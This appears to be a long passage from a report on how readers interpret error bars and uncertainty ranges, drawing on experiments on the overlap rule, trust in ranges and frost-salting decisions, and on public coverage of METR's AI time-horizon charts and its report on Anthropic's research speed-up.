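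A third kind of error bar, which runs from the lowest result to the highest, can mislead in the opposite way. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux illustrate in *Error bars in experimental biology* how this range, unlike a confidence interval, grows as researchers collect more data. For results that follow a bell curve, the range averages about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and about 4.1 for thirty. An evaluator who plots the full range will therefore appear less certain the more often they repeat a test.

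### The overlap rule

Checking for overlap can mislead even when two models answered different questions. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) describes a widespread belief, especially in medicine, that two results differ significantly when their 95% intervals just touch. But when the difference is just significant, intervals from separate samples can overlap by a little more than half the length of one arm (the part on one side of the average).

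Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant, because independent errors partly cancel out. If both averages have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, not twice as large. *Independent t tests and the 83 confidence interval* (2014) explains that the difference becomes significant when the averages are 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard errors apart. The intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 2 × 1.96, or about 3.9, standard errors apart. Any difference between about 2.8 and 3.9 standard errors is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

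Suppose one model scores 70% on 200 questions and another scores 80% on 200 different questions. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 64% to 76% and from 74% to 86%. But the ten-point difference has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. If the models had answered the same questions, as they usually do in AI tests, the evidence would normally be even stronger, for the reason Miller gives.

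Trained researchers often misjudge when error bars show a significant difference. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) describes an online experiment in which researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine moved two averages with error bars until the difference looked just significant. The correct position gives a p-value of .05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise 5% of the time if the true averages were equal. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), the 473 respondents placed 95% intervals too far apart, at an average p-value of .009, and standard error bars too close together, at .109.

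Both errors would be expected if many respondents simply made the bars touch. In large samples, touching 95% intervals correspond to a p-value of about .006, and touching standard error bars to about .16. The respondents' average answers fall near those values, though individuals may have used different strategies. Belia and colleagues concluded that many respondents did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar. Many also did not realize that it matters whether the two averages being compared come from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same group.

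Journalists may learn a version of the overlap rule from political polls. Correll and Gleicher report that the Associated Press recommends describing a candidate as leading only if the lead is more than twice the margin of error. For two separate samples with equal margins, this means the intervals must not overlap. A reporter who applied the rule to the scores of 70% and 80% would treat the models as tied, because the gap would need to be about 12 points.

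One remedy is to shorten each bar to 1.4 standard errors either side, roughly an 83% interval, so that two bars just touch when a difference is just significant. But the bars would then understate the uncertainty of each score on its own, and the touching rule would still fail for models that answered the same questions. Printing the difference between the scores with its own interval avoids both problems.

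### Does statistical training help?

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. Respondents read about a professor who reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements as true or false. All six were false by the strict definition of a confidence interval. First-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51 of them on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Self-rated experience with statistics had almost no correlation with results.

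The design probably makes the researchers look worse than they are. The questionnaire contained no correct statement and no "don't know" option, so a person who guessed every answer would accept three statements on average. Some of the errors are also technical. For example, 59% of researchers accepted that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. This confuses a confidence interval with a credible interval, which makes little difference to the numbers on a large test. Hoekstra and colleagues reject this defence and consider it a mistake to treat the two kinds of interval as interchangeable. After Miller and Ulrich criticised the survey's conclusions, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defended them.

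The most useful result for readers of AI reports may be that 86% of researchers accepted that the "null hypothesis" of a zero average was likely to be wrong, although the professor had not mentioned any hypothesis. Hoekstra and colleagues think people treat a confidence interval as just another significance test. An expert adviser who does this will tell a board whether a result is significant but may not say how large the effect could plausibly be.

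### Highs, lows and countable dots

People may also fail to see that an interval expresses uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) described readers of weather forecasts who mistook an interval meant for a single uncertain value for a forecast of a high and a low. If the forecast gave a daytime maximum of 15 to 20 degrees, such readers would expect the temperature to move between 15 and 20 during the day. Hoekstra and colleagues cite earlier work by Fidler in which more than half of the statistics students misinterpreted a confidence interval, and some made a similar mistake by taking it as the range of the observed scores.

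A quantile dotplot makes this mistake harder to make because it has no endpoints to misread. It divides the probability into equal shares, often 20 or 50, and shows each as a dot. In the invented test, with a range of 40% to 70% and a limit of 65%, two of 20 dots would lie above the limit if the probability followed a bell curve. Readers can count them and see that the chance of exceeding the limit is about one in ten, without knowing what a 95% interval is.

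In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) found that participants with incentives to decide well made better decisions when shown dotplots or curves giving the probability that the outcome is at or below each value. This is more relevant to a release decision than most chart experiments because participants had to act on the display, not just describe it. But people catch buses repeatedly and get quick feedback, while a board decides on a release once and may never learn how close the model was to the limit.

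Animations also let viewers count outcomes. Each frame of a hypothetical outcome plot shows one random draw from the distribution, so viewers can see how often one option beats the other. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that viewers estimated that frequency more accurately from these plots than from error bars or violin plots. Hofman and colleagues included them in the boulder experiment and found no significant advantage over static prediction intervals. They suspect that an easy preceding question about the standard boulder helped everyone answer sensibly. For now, a static chart of individual outcomes seems good enough, and it also works in a printed system card.

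### Predictions for a system-card chart

Suppose a system card uses filled bars to show that an old model succeeded on 70% of dangerous tasks and a new model on 80%, with 95% intervals based on 200 tasks for each model. The experiments above used polls, boulders and other invented results rather than AI evaluations, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them.

Readers who know the overlap rule would probably conclude, wrongly, that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. This mistake is most likely among people with some training and journalists used to polls. Readers who don't know the rule would probably see that the new model is ahead and slightly exaggerate its lead, as Correll and Gleicher's participants did with bars.

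If the developer ran 2,000 tasks and got the same scores, the intervals would shrink to about 68% to 72% and 78% to 82%. Readers would no longer make the overlap mistake, but they would be more likely to make the boulder mistake and might expect the new model to do better on almost any task. If the two models' results were unrelated, the new model would do better on 24% of tasks, worse on 14%, and equally well on the rest, regardless of how many tasks the developer ran. The illusion should be weaker in a trial with ten participants per group, because its confidence intervals are about a third as wide as the spread of individual results, compared with about a thirtieth in the boulder experiment.

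The within-the-bar bias would make a true rate of 76% seem likelier than 84%, so readers would tend to underestimate the danger. On a chart of safe responses, where a higher bar is better, the same bias would make the model seem less safe than it is. A reader who made the mistake Savelli and Joslyn describe would take 74% and 86% for the extremes of the new model's performance, and might think the evaluators knew both exactly.

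If the developer left the error bars off the chart and gave the margins only in a note below it, the within-the-bar bias might disappear, but readers would probably judge the scores less accurately and more confidently. Correll and Gleicher's evidence for this comes from just 48 people, but the drop in accuracy was the largest effect in any of their experiments.

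## Experiments on trust in ranges and on decisions near a limit

A developer may hesitate to publish ranges because admitting uncertainty could make its figures, or the company itself, look unreliable. Even a range that readers trust is of little use unless it helps them make decisions, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Experiments show how ranges affect trust in official statistics and how people use uncertain weather forecasts to make decisions near a limit.

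### Do ranges lower trust?

The main evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments and a field experiment with 5,780 participants in all. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate with a verbal statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

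| What participants read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and words | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Participants rated trust from 1 to 7. The uncertainty score is the average of ratings on a 7-point and a 10-point scale. The words significantly lowered trust in both the numbers and their source, but the range did not significantly lower either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found that ranges lowered trust in the numbers slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for words. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

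The field experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered the questions, those shown the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did. All the respondents had chosen to take part, and they already thought well of the statisticians, so they may have been less likely than the general public to lose trust.

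In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report a similar result from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a point on a 7-point scale and did not significantly change trust in the people who produced it.

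The format of a range may affect trust. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but adding "±99,000", which gives the same information, lowered it by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, on migration, "±" did not significantly lower trust. The evidence against it is therefore mixed, but a developer loses nothing by writing out both ends. A range without a central estimate also lowered trust, which is another reason to print the estimate that Dieckmann's readers found helpful.

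No format significantly raised trust in these experiments, so they don't support the hope that openness about uncertainty earns it. Kerr and colleagues do cite studies of earthquake and climate projections in which trust rose. They also cite an earlier COVID-19 experiment in which a range for predicted deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. Johnson and Slovic had found that some readers took ranges as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of incompetence.

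People's views on migration did not change how they reacted to the range, even though the subject is divisive in Britain. Dieckmann and colleagues, by contrast, found motivated reading. A company reporting on its own product may have more trouble gaining readers' trust, because they know it wants to release the model. The experiments used figures from official reports, so they can't show whether readers would take a company's range as candour or as an excuse.

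### Do readers notice the range?

Ranges may preserve trust partly because readers barely notice them. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues told British adults that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week. Some also read a range of 439 to 698, and others read a sentence saying that the number was uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 7, mean perceived uncertainty was 3.70 with the range, 3.72 with no mention of uncertainty and 4.54 with the sentence. The pattern was the same for a forecast for the following week (3.94, 3.99 and 4.44), although its range was much wider, from 371 to 1,081.

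Readers also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some participants a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. This fourfold difference had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether a range was large or small without more context. Only 54% of participants in that experiment correctly recalled the number they had just read.

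Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because participants in most of the experiments noticed the range. If people lose trust only to the extent that they notice uncertainty, ranges and words should reduce trust about equally for each unit of perceived uncertainty. In the pooled results of van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number fell by about 0.35 units per unit of perceived uncertainty with a range, and by about 0.63 with words. This suggests that ranges have another advantage, perhaps because stating exact bounds looks competent, but Kerr's survey of 12 countries shows no sign of one, with ratios of about 0.9 for ranges and 0.7 for words. These comparisons of small effects are too rough to settle which explanation is right.

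Stable trust is not always a good result for an AI report. A score based on 20 questions deserves less trust than one based on 2,000, but a reader who ignores the width of the range will trust both equally. A developer could explain, for example, that a range is too wide to show whether the model is below the limit. It should not replace the range with a vague caution, which lowers trust without telling readers how large the uncertainty is. The word "estimated" is no better, since in the third experiment it did not lower trust but also did not make the number seem less certain.

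### Why a wide range can look both safe and ignorant

Width matters more when readers see two ranges side by side. In five experiments reported in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed 923 people forecasts from two imaginary teams of scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The first forecast is more likely to be right, because it includes every value in the second and more. But it is also less precise, which suggests that the team knows less.

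When Løhre and colleagues asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most people chose the narrow one. But when asked which was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, though logically everyone should have, and about a quarter chose the narrow one. In one experiment, participants also compared the teams' trustworthiness, knowledge, models and competence, and on average slightly favoured the team with the narrow range.

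This judgement is reasonable if both ranges have the same confidence level, since an evaluator who asks more questions gets a narrower range and knows more. But an evaluator could also get a narrower range by reporting one standard error either side instead of a 95% interval, and so look more expert without knowing more. An evaluator who widens a range to allow for related questions or an unreliable grader may look less competent than one who ignores these sources of error.

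Stating the confidence level should help. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people considered a wide range with 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. The level also has to be meaningful, which is doubtful when the range comes from someone's judgement. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of this research, describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for how long tasks would take whether they had to be 90%, 75% or 50% confident.

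Precision does not always make an expert more credible. In an early experiment that Teigen describes, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. But when he asked another group which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one. People expect precision in some fields, such as medicine, and distrust it in others, such as political forecasting. AI evaluation is too new for most lay readers to know what precision to expect.

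Readers' trust in a range also depends on the source of the uncertainty. A wide range for air fares can show that a travel agent knows the market, because fares vary, but a wide range for the distance to the destination suggests ignorance. A model's success rate on a given set of tasks is more like the distance, so readers will probably take a wide range for it as a lack of knowledge. They might accept a wide range more readily if the report explains that it shows how much the model's results vary between kinds of task.

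Listeners also tend to take a confident speaker for an expert, but Teigen notes that confidence can backfire once they learn how accurate the speaker was. Readers of AI reports seldom learn a model's true success rate, so an overconfident evaluator may keep an undeserved reputation longer than an overconfident weather forecaster would.

Teigen also reports that people judged a forecast correct if the outcome fell anywhere within its range, even at an end, and much less accurate if the outcome fell just outside. The stated confidence level did not affect these judgments, which adds to the case against printing only a 75% interval when a score is near a danger limit.

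### Decisions near freezing

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied decisions that depend on whether the temperature will fall below freezing. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three such experiments in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or lower, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They then saw the actual temperature. The budget was imaginary, but students could earn a few real dollars by managing it well.

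With these costs, salting saves money in the long run when the chance of freezing is 17% or more. In the first experiment, LeClerc did not tell the 304 students about this limit. Each student saw one of four kinds of forecast. The simplest gave only the expected temperature. Two others added the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. The fourth added advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% limit. No forecast gave a range of temperatures, so the experiment tests how people use a probability that an evaluator could calculate from a range, not how they would use the range itself.

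| Forecast | Avoidable cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With days in 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

The avoidable cost is how much more a student's choices could be expected to cost, on average, than the best choices. Adding the chance of freezing to the forecasts reduced this cost by about a third and raised students' trust in them. When LeClerc doubled the forecast error, everyone did worse, but students who saw the chance of freezing declined less. However, the figures in the table cover only the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the less accurate forecasts first, it made no significant difference which of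 the four kinds of forecast they were given.

The last column matters most for decisions near a limit. Students who saw a percentage used less salt on nights when they didn't need it, but just above the 17% limit they more often failed to salt than students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc notes that an earlier experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn also found no benefit from percentages when a low chance of freezing called for action.

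The students had probably set their own limits too high. In the group that saw percentages, 20 students reported using the chance of freezing as a cut-off, and their average cut-off was 31%. Of the 226 students in the three groups without advice, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. A board also needs to know what chance is too high. Otherwise, it could read "a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold" and feel reassured when its own policy requires caution.

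### Does advice work better than a probability?

In the first experiment, students who received advice did not save significantly more than those who saw only the temperature, although officials sometimes ask for advice instead of more numbers. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

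In the second experiment, some of the 169 students read how the 17% limit followed from the costs, and others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly reduced costs or raised trust, although students who received advice made somewhat fewer mistakes close to the limit.

False alarms may be part of the reason. In the first experiment, the advice was to salt on 42 of the 60 nights, but the temperature fell to freezing on only 17 of those 42. The advice was good because one penalty cost as much as salting six times, but it must have looked wasteful. Students followed it for an average of three nights before giving up. A developer's safety staff could lose influence in the same way if they repeatedly call for precautions that later seem unnecessary.

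In the third experiment, 178 students saw either the temperature alone or the temperature with both advice and the chance of freezing. Those with the extra information made better choices, and LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. But no group saw the chance without the advice, so the experiment can't show that the advice added anything. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier conference summary, reported that the combination was no better than the chance alone. Nor did it reduce failures to salt just above the limit, which were 60% with the chance given as a percentage, 51% with it given as days in 100, and 55% with the temperature alone.

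Later work supports the idea that including probabilities helps. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn repeated the task with 354 students, varied how often the advice caused false alarms, and concluded that warnings work best when they include a probability. In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues paid University of Exeter students to pick the most probable temperature outcomes. Students who saw uncertainty information chose better on average, and participants may have improved with practice. The participants in all these studies were students, even when they played managers, so the results may not hold for experienced officials or executives.

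### How a model release differs

Salting a road and delaying a model both mean accepting a sure loss to avoid a possible larger one. People facing this choice often prefer to gamble, and the students LeClerc tested took too much risk overall. That tendency could well affect a release decision, but several features of the road task have no close equivalent there.

The students made 120 similar decisions, so a rule that worked well on average was clearly the right one for them. A board makes few decisions about releasing a dangerous model, and a single bad outcome could outweigh all the good ones. LeClerc cites research showing that people tend to underestimate the chance of a rare event after repeatedly seeing it fail to happen, but may give it too much weight when they only read about its probability. A board might therefore be more cautious than the students when it faces its first close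 decision, and become less cautious after several releases without visible harm.

A board also gets much less feedback than the students or people catching buses. Even a year without an incident doesn't prove that the model was below the limit, since the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

LeClerc fixed the costs in advance and made sure that the stated chances matched how often the temperature fell to freezing. A board can estimate the revenue it would lose by waiting, but it has no agreed figure for the harm a model might cause, so directors who accept the same probability may still disagree about whether to release. The probability itself may be wrong if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The students paid for both the salt and the penalties from the same budget, but the company would bear most of the cost of a delay while outsiders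 might suffer much of the harm.

Finally, each student read the forecast and made the decision alone. In a company, evaluators write the report, managers summarise it and directors discuss the summary. If a manager shortens "55% (40% to 70%)" to "about 55%", the directors can't take the range into account, even if they would have understood it.

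## How non-specialists have read AI evaluation results

None of the participants in the experiments described so far were reading AI evaluation results. Public writing about such results partly fills this gap. The most informative example is the response to a METR chart that tracks the length of software tasks AI models can complete. METR publishes 95% intervals with its estimates, the recent ones are very wide, and the chart has reached an unusually large audience. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted screenshots of it on X. He also cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

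Public reactions can show that a misreading occurs, but not how common it is. People who post about a chart probably feel more strongly about it than people who only glance at it. Many of them are also specialists, and a statistician's correct reading of an interval is not evidence that a legislator would read it correctly. Specialists' mistakes are more informative, because lay readers are likely to make them too.

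### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's test has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to work that takes a person many hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task between them, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts the tasks on its own, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

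METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes on the task. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds p/(1 − p) are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂ t equals α/β.

If each doubling of a task's length halved the odds of success, the odds would equal the model's 50% horizon divided by the task's length. A model with a 16-hour horizon would have odds of 16 to 1 on a one-hour task, or a 94% chance. Its chance would be 50% on a 16-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. An 80% chance needs odds of 4 to 1, so the same model's 80% horizon would be four hours. METR's real curves have other slopes, but they all decline gradually, and none has a length below which the model always succeeds.

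The interval comes from the bootstrap, the resampling method that Arawjo criticised. METR's software draws new sets of tasks at random from the existing ones, so a set can include some tasks several times and leave others out. It calculates a horizon for each set, then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those horizons.

### Why the intervals have widened

METR wrote in January 2026 that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but were wider for current models such as Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6.

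| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is 11 times the lower end, or about three and a half doublings. Horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months, and at that rate the interval covers about 14 months of progress.

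The intervals widen because the test is running out of tasks that the best models fail. A simple curve sets the odds of success equal to the model's horizon divided by the task's length. On that curve, if a test had eight tasks of 16 hours each, a model that solved four would have even odds and a horizon of 16 hours. One more success would raise the odds to 5 to 3 and the horizon to 27 hours, and one fewer would lower the horizon to just under 10. Bootstrapping the eight results gives anything from one success to seven, so the interval runs from about 2 hours to 112. If there were 80 such tasks and the model solved 40, the interval would run from about 10 hours to 25. A model that solved all eight would have no measurable horizon, because the results would not show where it starts to fail.

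METR's real test also contains many shorter tasks, which reduce the uncertainty, mainly at the lower end. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Lee writes that the hardest tasks in the later version take about 30 hours. The upper end for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice as long as any task the model attempted, so it depends on extending the curve past the data. The lower end is within the range of task lengths that METR did give the model. This difference explains why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

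METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His starting figure is higher than the 12 hours in the table, probably because he was recalling the estimate from before METR fixed a modelling mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

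An interval this lopsided could easily lead readers to make the midpoint error that Johnson and Slovic's stories provoked. The midpoint of 5 and 66 hours is about 36 hours, three times the estimate. The chart's logarithmic axis makes the interval look modest because each doubling takes up the same height. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than 14 doublings above that for GPT-2, which could manage tasks of about two seconds, while the interval covers fewer than four. On an ordinary axis, the interval would be five times as long as the distance from zero to the estimate.

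Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Miller compares scores question by question in this situation. METR accordingly says that the error bars for relative comparisons are a bit smaller, though it sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Lee, a journalist, considers a larger gap and reads the evidence well. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concludes that the newer model is better but that nobody can say by how much, and that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A reader who applied the overlap rule would call the two models equal, since six hours lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

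### The misreadings METR listed

METR's January note was written by one of the original study's main authors, who thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. The author had no idea whether the true time horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Several other items on the list concern what the number measures. A five-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour the model can replace half the time, not to how long the model works alone. A model that solves a task is usually much faster than a person. The horizon also does not apply to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

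A 50% horizon of five hours also does not mean that people can hand the model every shorter task. According to the note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the simple curve above, a 98% chance needs odds of 49 to 1, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach it only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less. For a real model, that figure would be a guess. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than its whole test contains.

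The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times feature from April 2026, contains two of these misreadings. The reporter writes that people wanted to know how long AI systems could work before getting stuck, and presents METR's research as an attempt to find out. He also writes that METR's chart shows the length of task agents could complete "reliably", although half of the attempts at such a task fail. He made these mistakes after spending an afternoon at METR's office listening to technical explanations. He does warn readers that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace.

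Some of the confusion predates the wide intervals. In 2025, Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that many people took METR's first study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, partly blamed METR for how readers understood the study. He thought the technical report was mostly careful, but METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications. If he is right, some lay readers never saw the caveats because they read only the summaries.

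In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the chart with a horizon of about 16 hours, and alarmed posts spread on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure refers to 50% success and only to software tasks. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that the model was too capable for METR's test to measure. Marcus called this a red herring because the model still fails many of the tasks if one demands 80% or 95% success.

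A stricter success standard does not make the measurement more trustworthy, though Marcus is right that it leaves more room for improvement and that 50% success is far from reliable. Readers who switch to METR's 80% chart do get an answer about reliability, but it is less dependable than it looks, because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the 80% point separately from the 50% point. METR notes that a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks than the model actually has. Moss, a critic of METR's statistics, claims in the title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

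### Which accounts gave a range

Nine public accounts of METR's work allow a rough comparison, and six of them concern time horizons. Three of the six are the New York Times feature, Lee's article and Marcus's reply of May 2026. The fourth is a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The other two relay articles published elsewhere. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays one from MIT Technology Review, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays one from The Information.

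The other three accounts concern a different result, METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which was based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, covered the report in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Rodriguez discussed it on a podcast, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and Zvi wrote a commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.

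| Account | Main figure | Range given with it |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian Express | Task length doubles every seven months, recently every three to four | None |
| Lee | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Marcus | 16 hours | None |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Tenfold growth a year | None |
| Newsroom America | Task length doubles every four months | None |
| Faisal | About a work week | None |
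| Infobae | Progress about twice as fast | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Rodriguez | Progress about twice as fast | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Zvi | Progress about twice as fast | 1.3 to 3 times |

One of the six accounts of time horizons gave a range with its main figure, while all three accounts of the speed-up did. The nine accounts are not a representative sample of the coverage, and the last column records only whether a range accompanied the main figure, so some accounts may have given one elsewhere. Still, the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

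Where METR put the range may partly explain why some accounts left it out. The central conclusion of the Anthropic report, as Zvi reproduces it, gives the range in brackets straight after the estimate, so anyone who copied the sentence also copied the range. Lee found the interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering over a dot on METR's web page, and a screenshot of the chart would not show it. But METR also wrote out the interval for Opus 4.5 in full beside the estimate, so placement can't fully explain the omissions. Four of the accounts without a range also reported a growth rate or a rounded length of time instead of METR's estimate for a particular model, so their writers would have had to look for a different range to include one.

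Growth rates also cause confusion. Tenfold growth a year is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months (3.3 doublings make a factor of ten), but it sounds far more dramatic. The rates depend on the starting date, too. METR's January note gives a doubling time of six to seven months for the long-run trend, while the figures of about four months refer to recent years. A reader who saw both without the dates might think METR had revised its estimate.

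A wide range can also lead people to dismiss an estimate that is still informative. In a LessWrong discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one participant quoted the full interval for Opus 4.5 and concluded that there was not enough data for reliable conclusions. That is true of the exact horizon, but even the lower end of the interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, is 27 times GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes. If the GPT-4 estimate were too low by a factor of two, the ratio would still be almost 14. The interval therefore shows that models improved enormously in under three years, although it is too wide to rank two neighbouring models.

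Infobae gives two ranges for the speed-up. The first is a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9, calculated from Anthropic's own index of test results. The second, 1.3 to 3, is the range METR thought possible for the true figure. It is presumably wider because it allows for doubts that the confidence interval leaves out, some of which Infobae mentions, such as the index's reliance on tasks that are easy to check. Zvi labels the wider range "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, which could lead readers to think it was calculated from a formula.

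Giving a range evidently does not ensure that readers, or the writer, consider its ends. Rodriguez reports the range but explains the result only through the central estimate, two years of progress in one. The lower end would mean about 16 months of progress in a year, and the upper end three years. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised extra precautions once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and that threshold falls inside the range. Zvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but the range alone does not establish that.

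There is much less evidence about investors and politicians. The New York Times feature portrays Wall Street investors as obsessed with the chart and says that some company heads have radically changed their strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. It suggests that it is only a slight exaggeration to say the chart may be holding up the stock market. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls for an AI slowdown, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders. These secondhand accounts don't show whether any investor or senator noticed the intervals or would have acted differently without them.

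### What the intervals leave out

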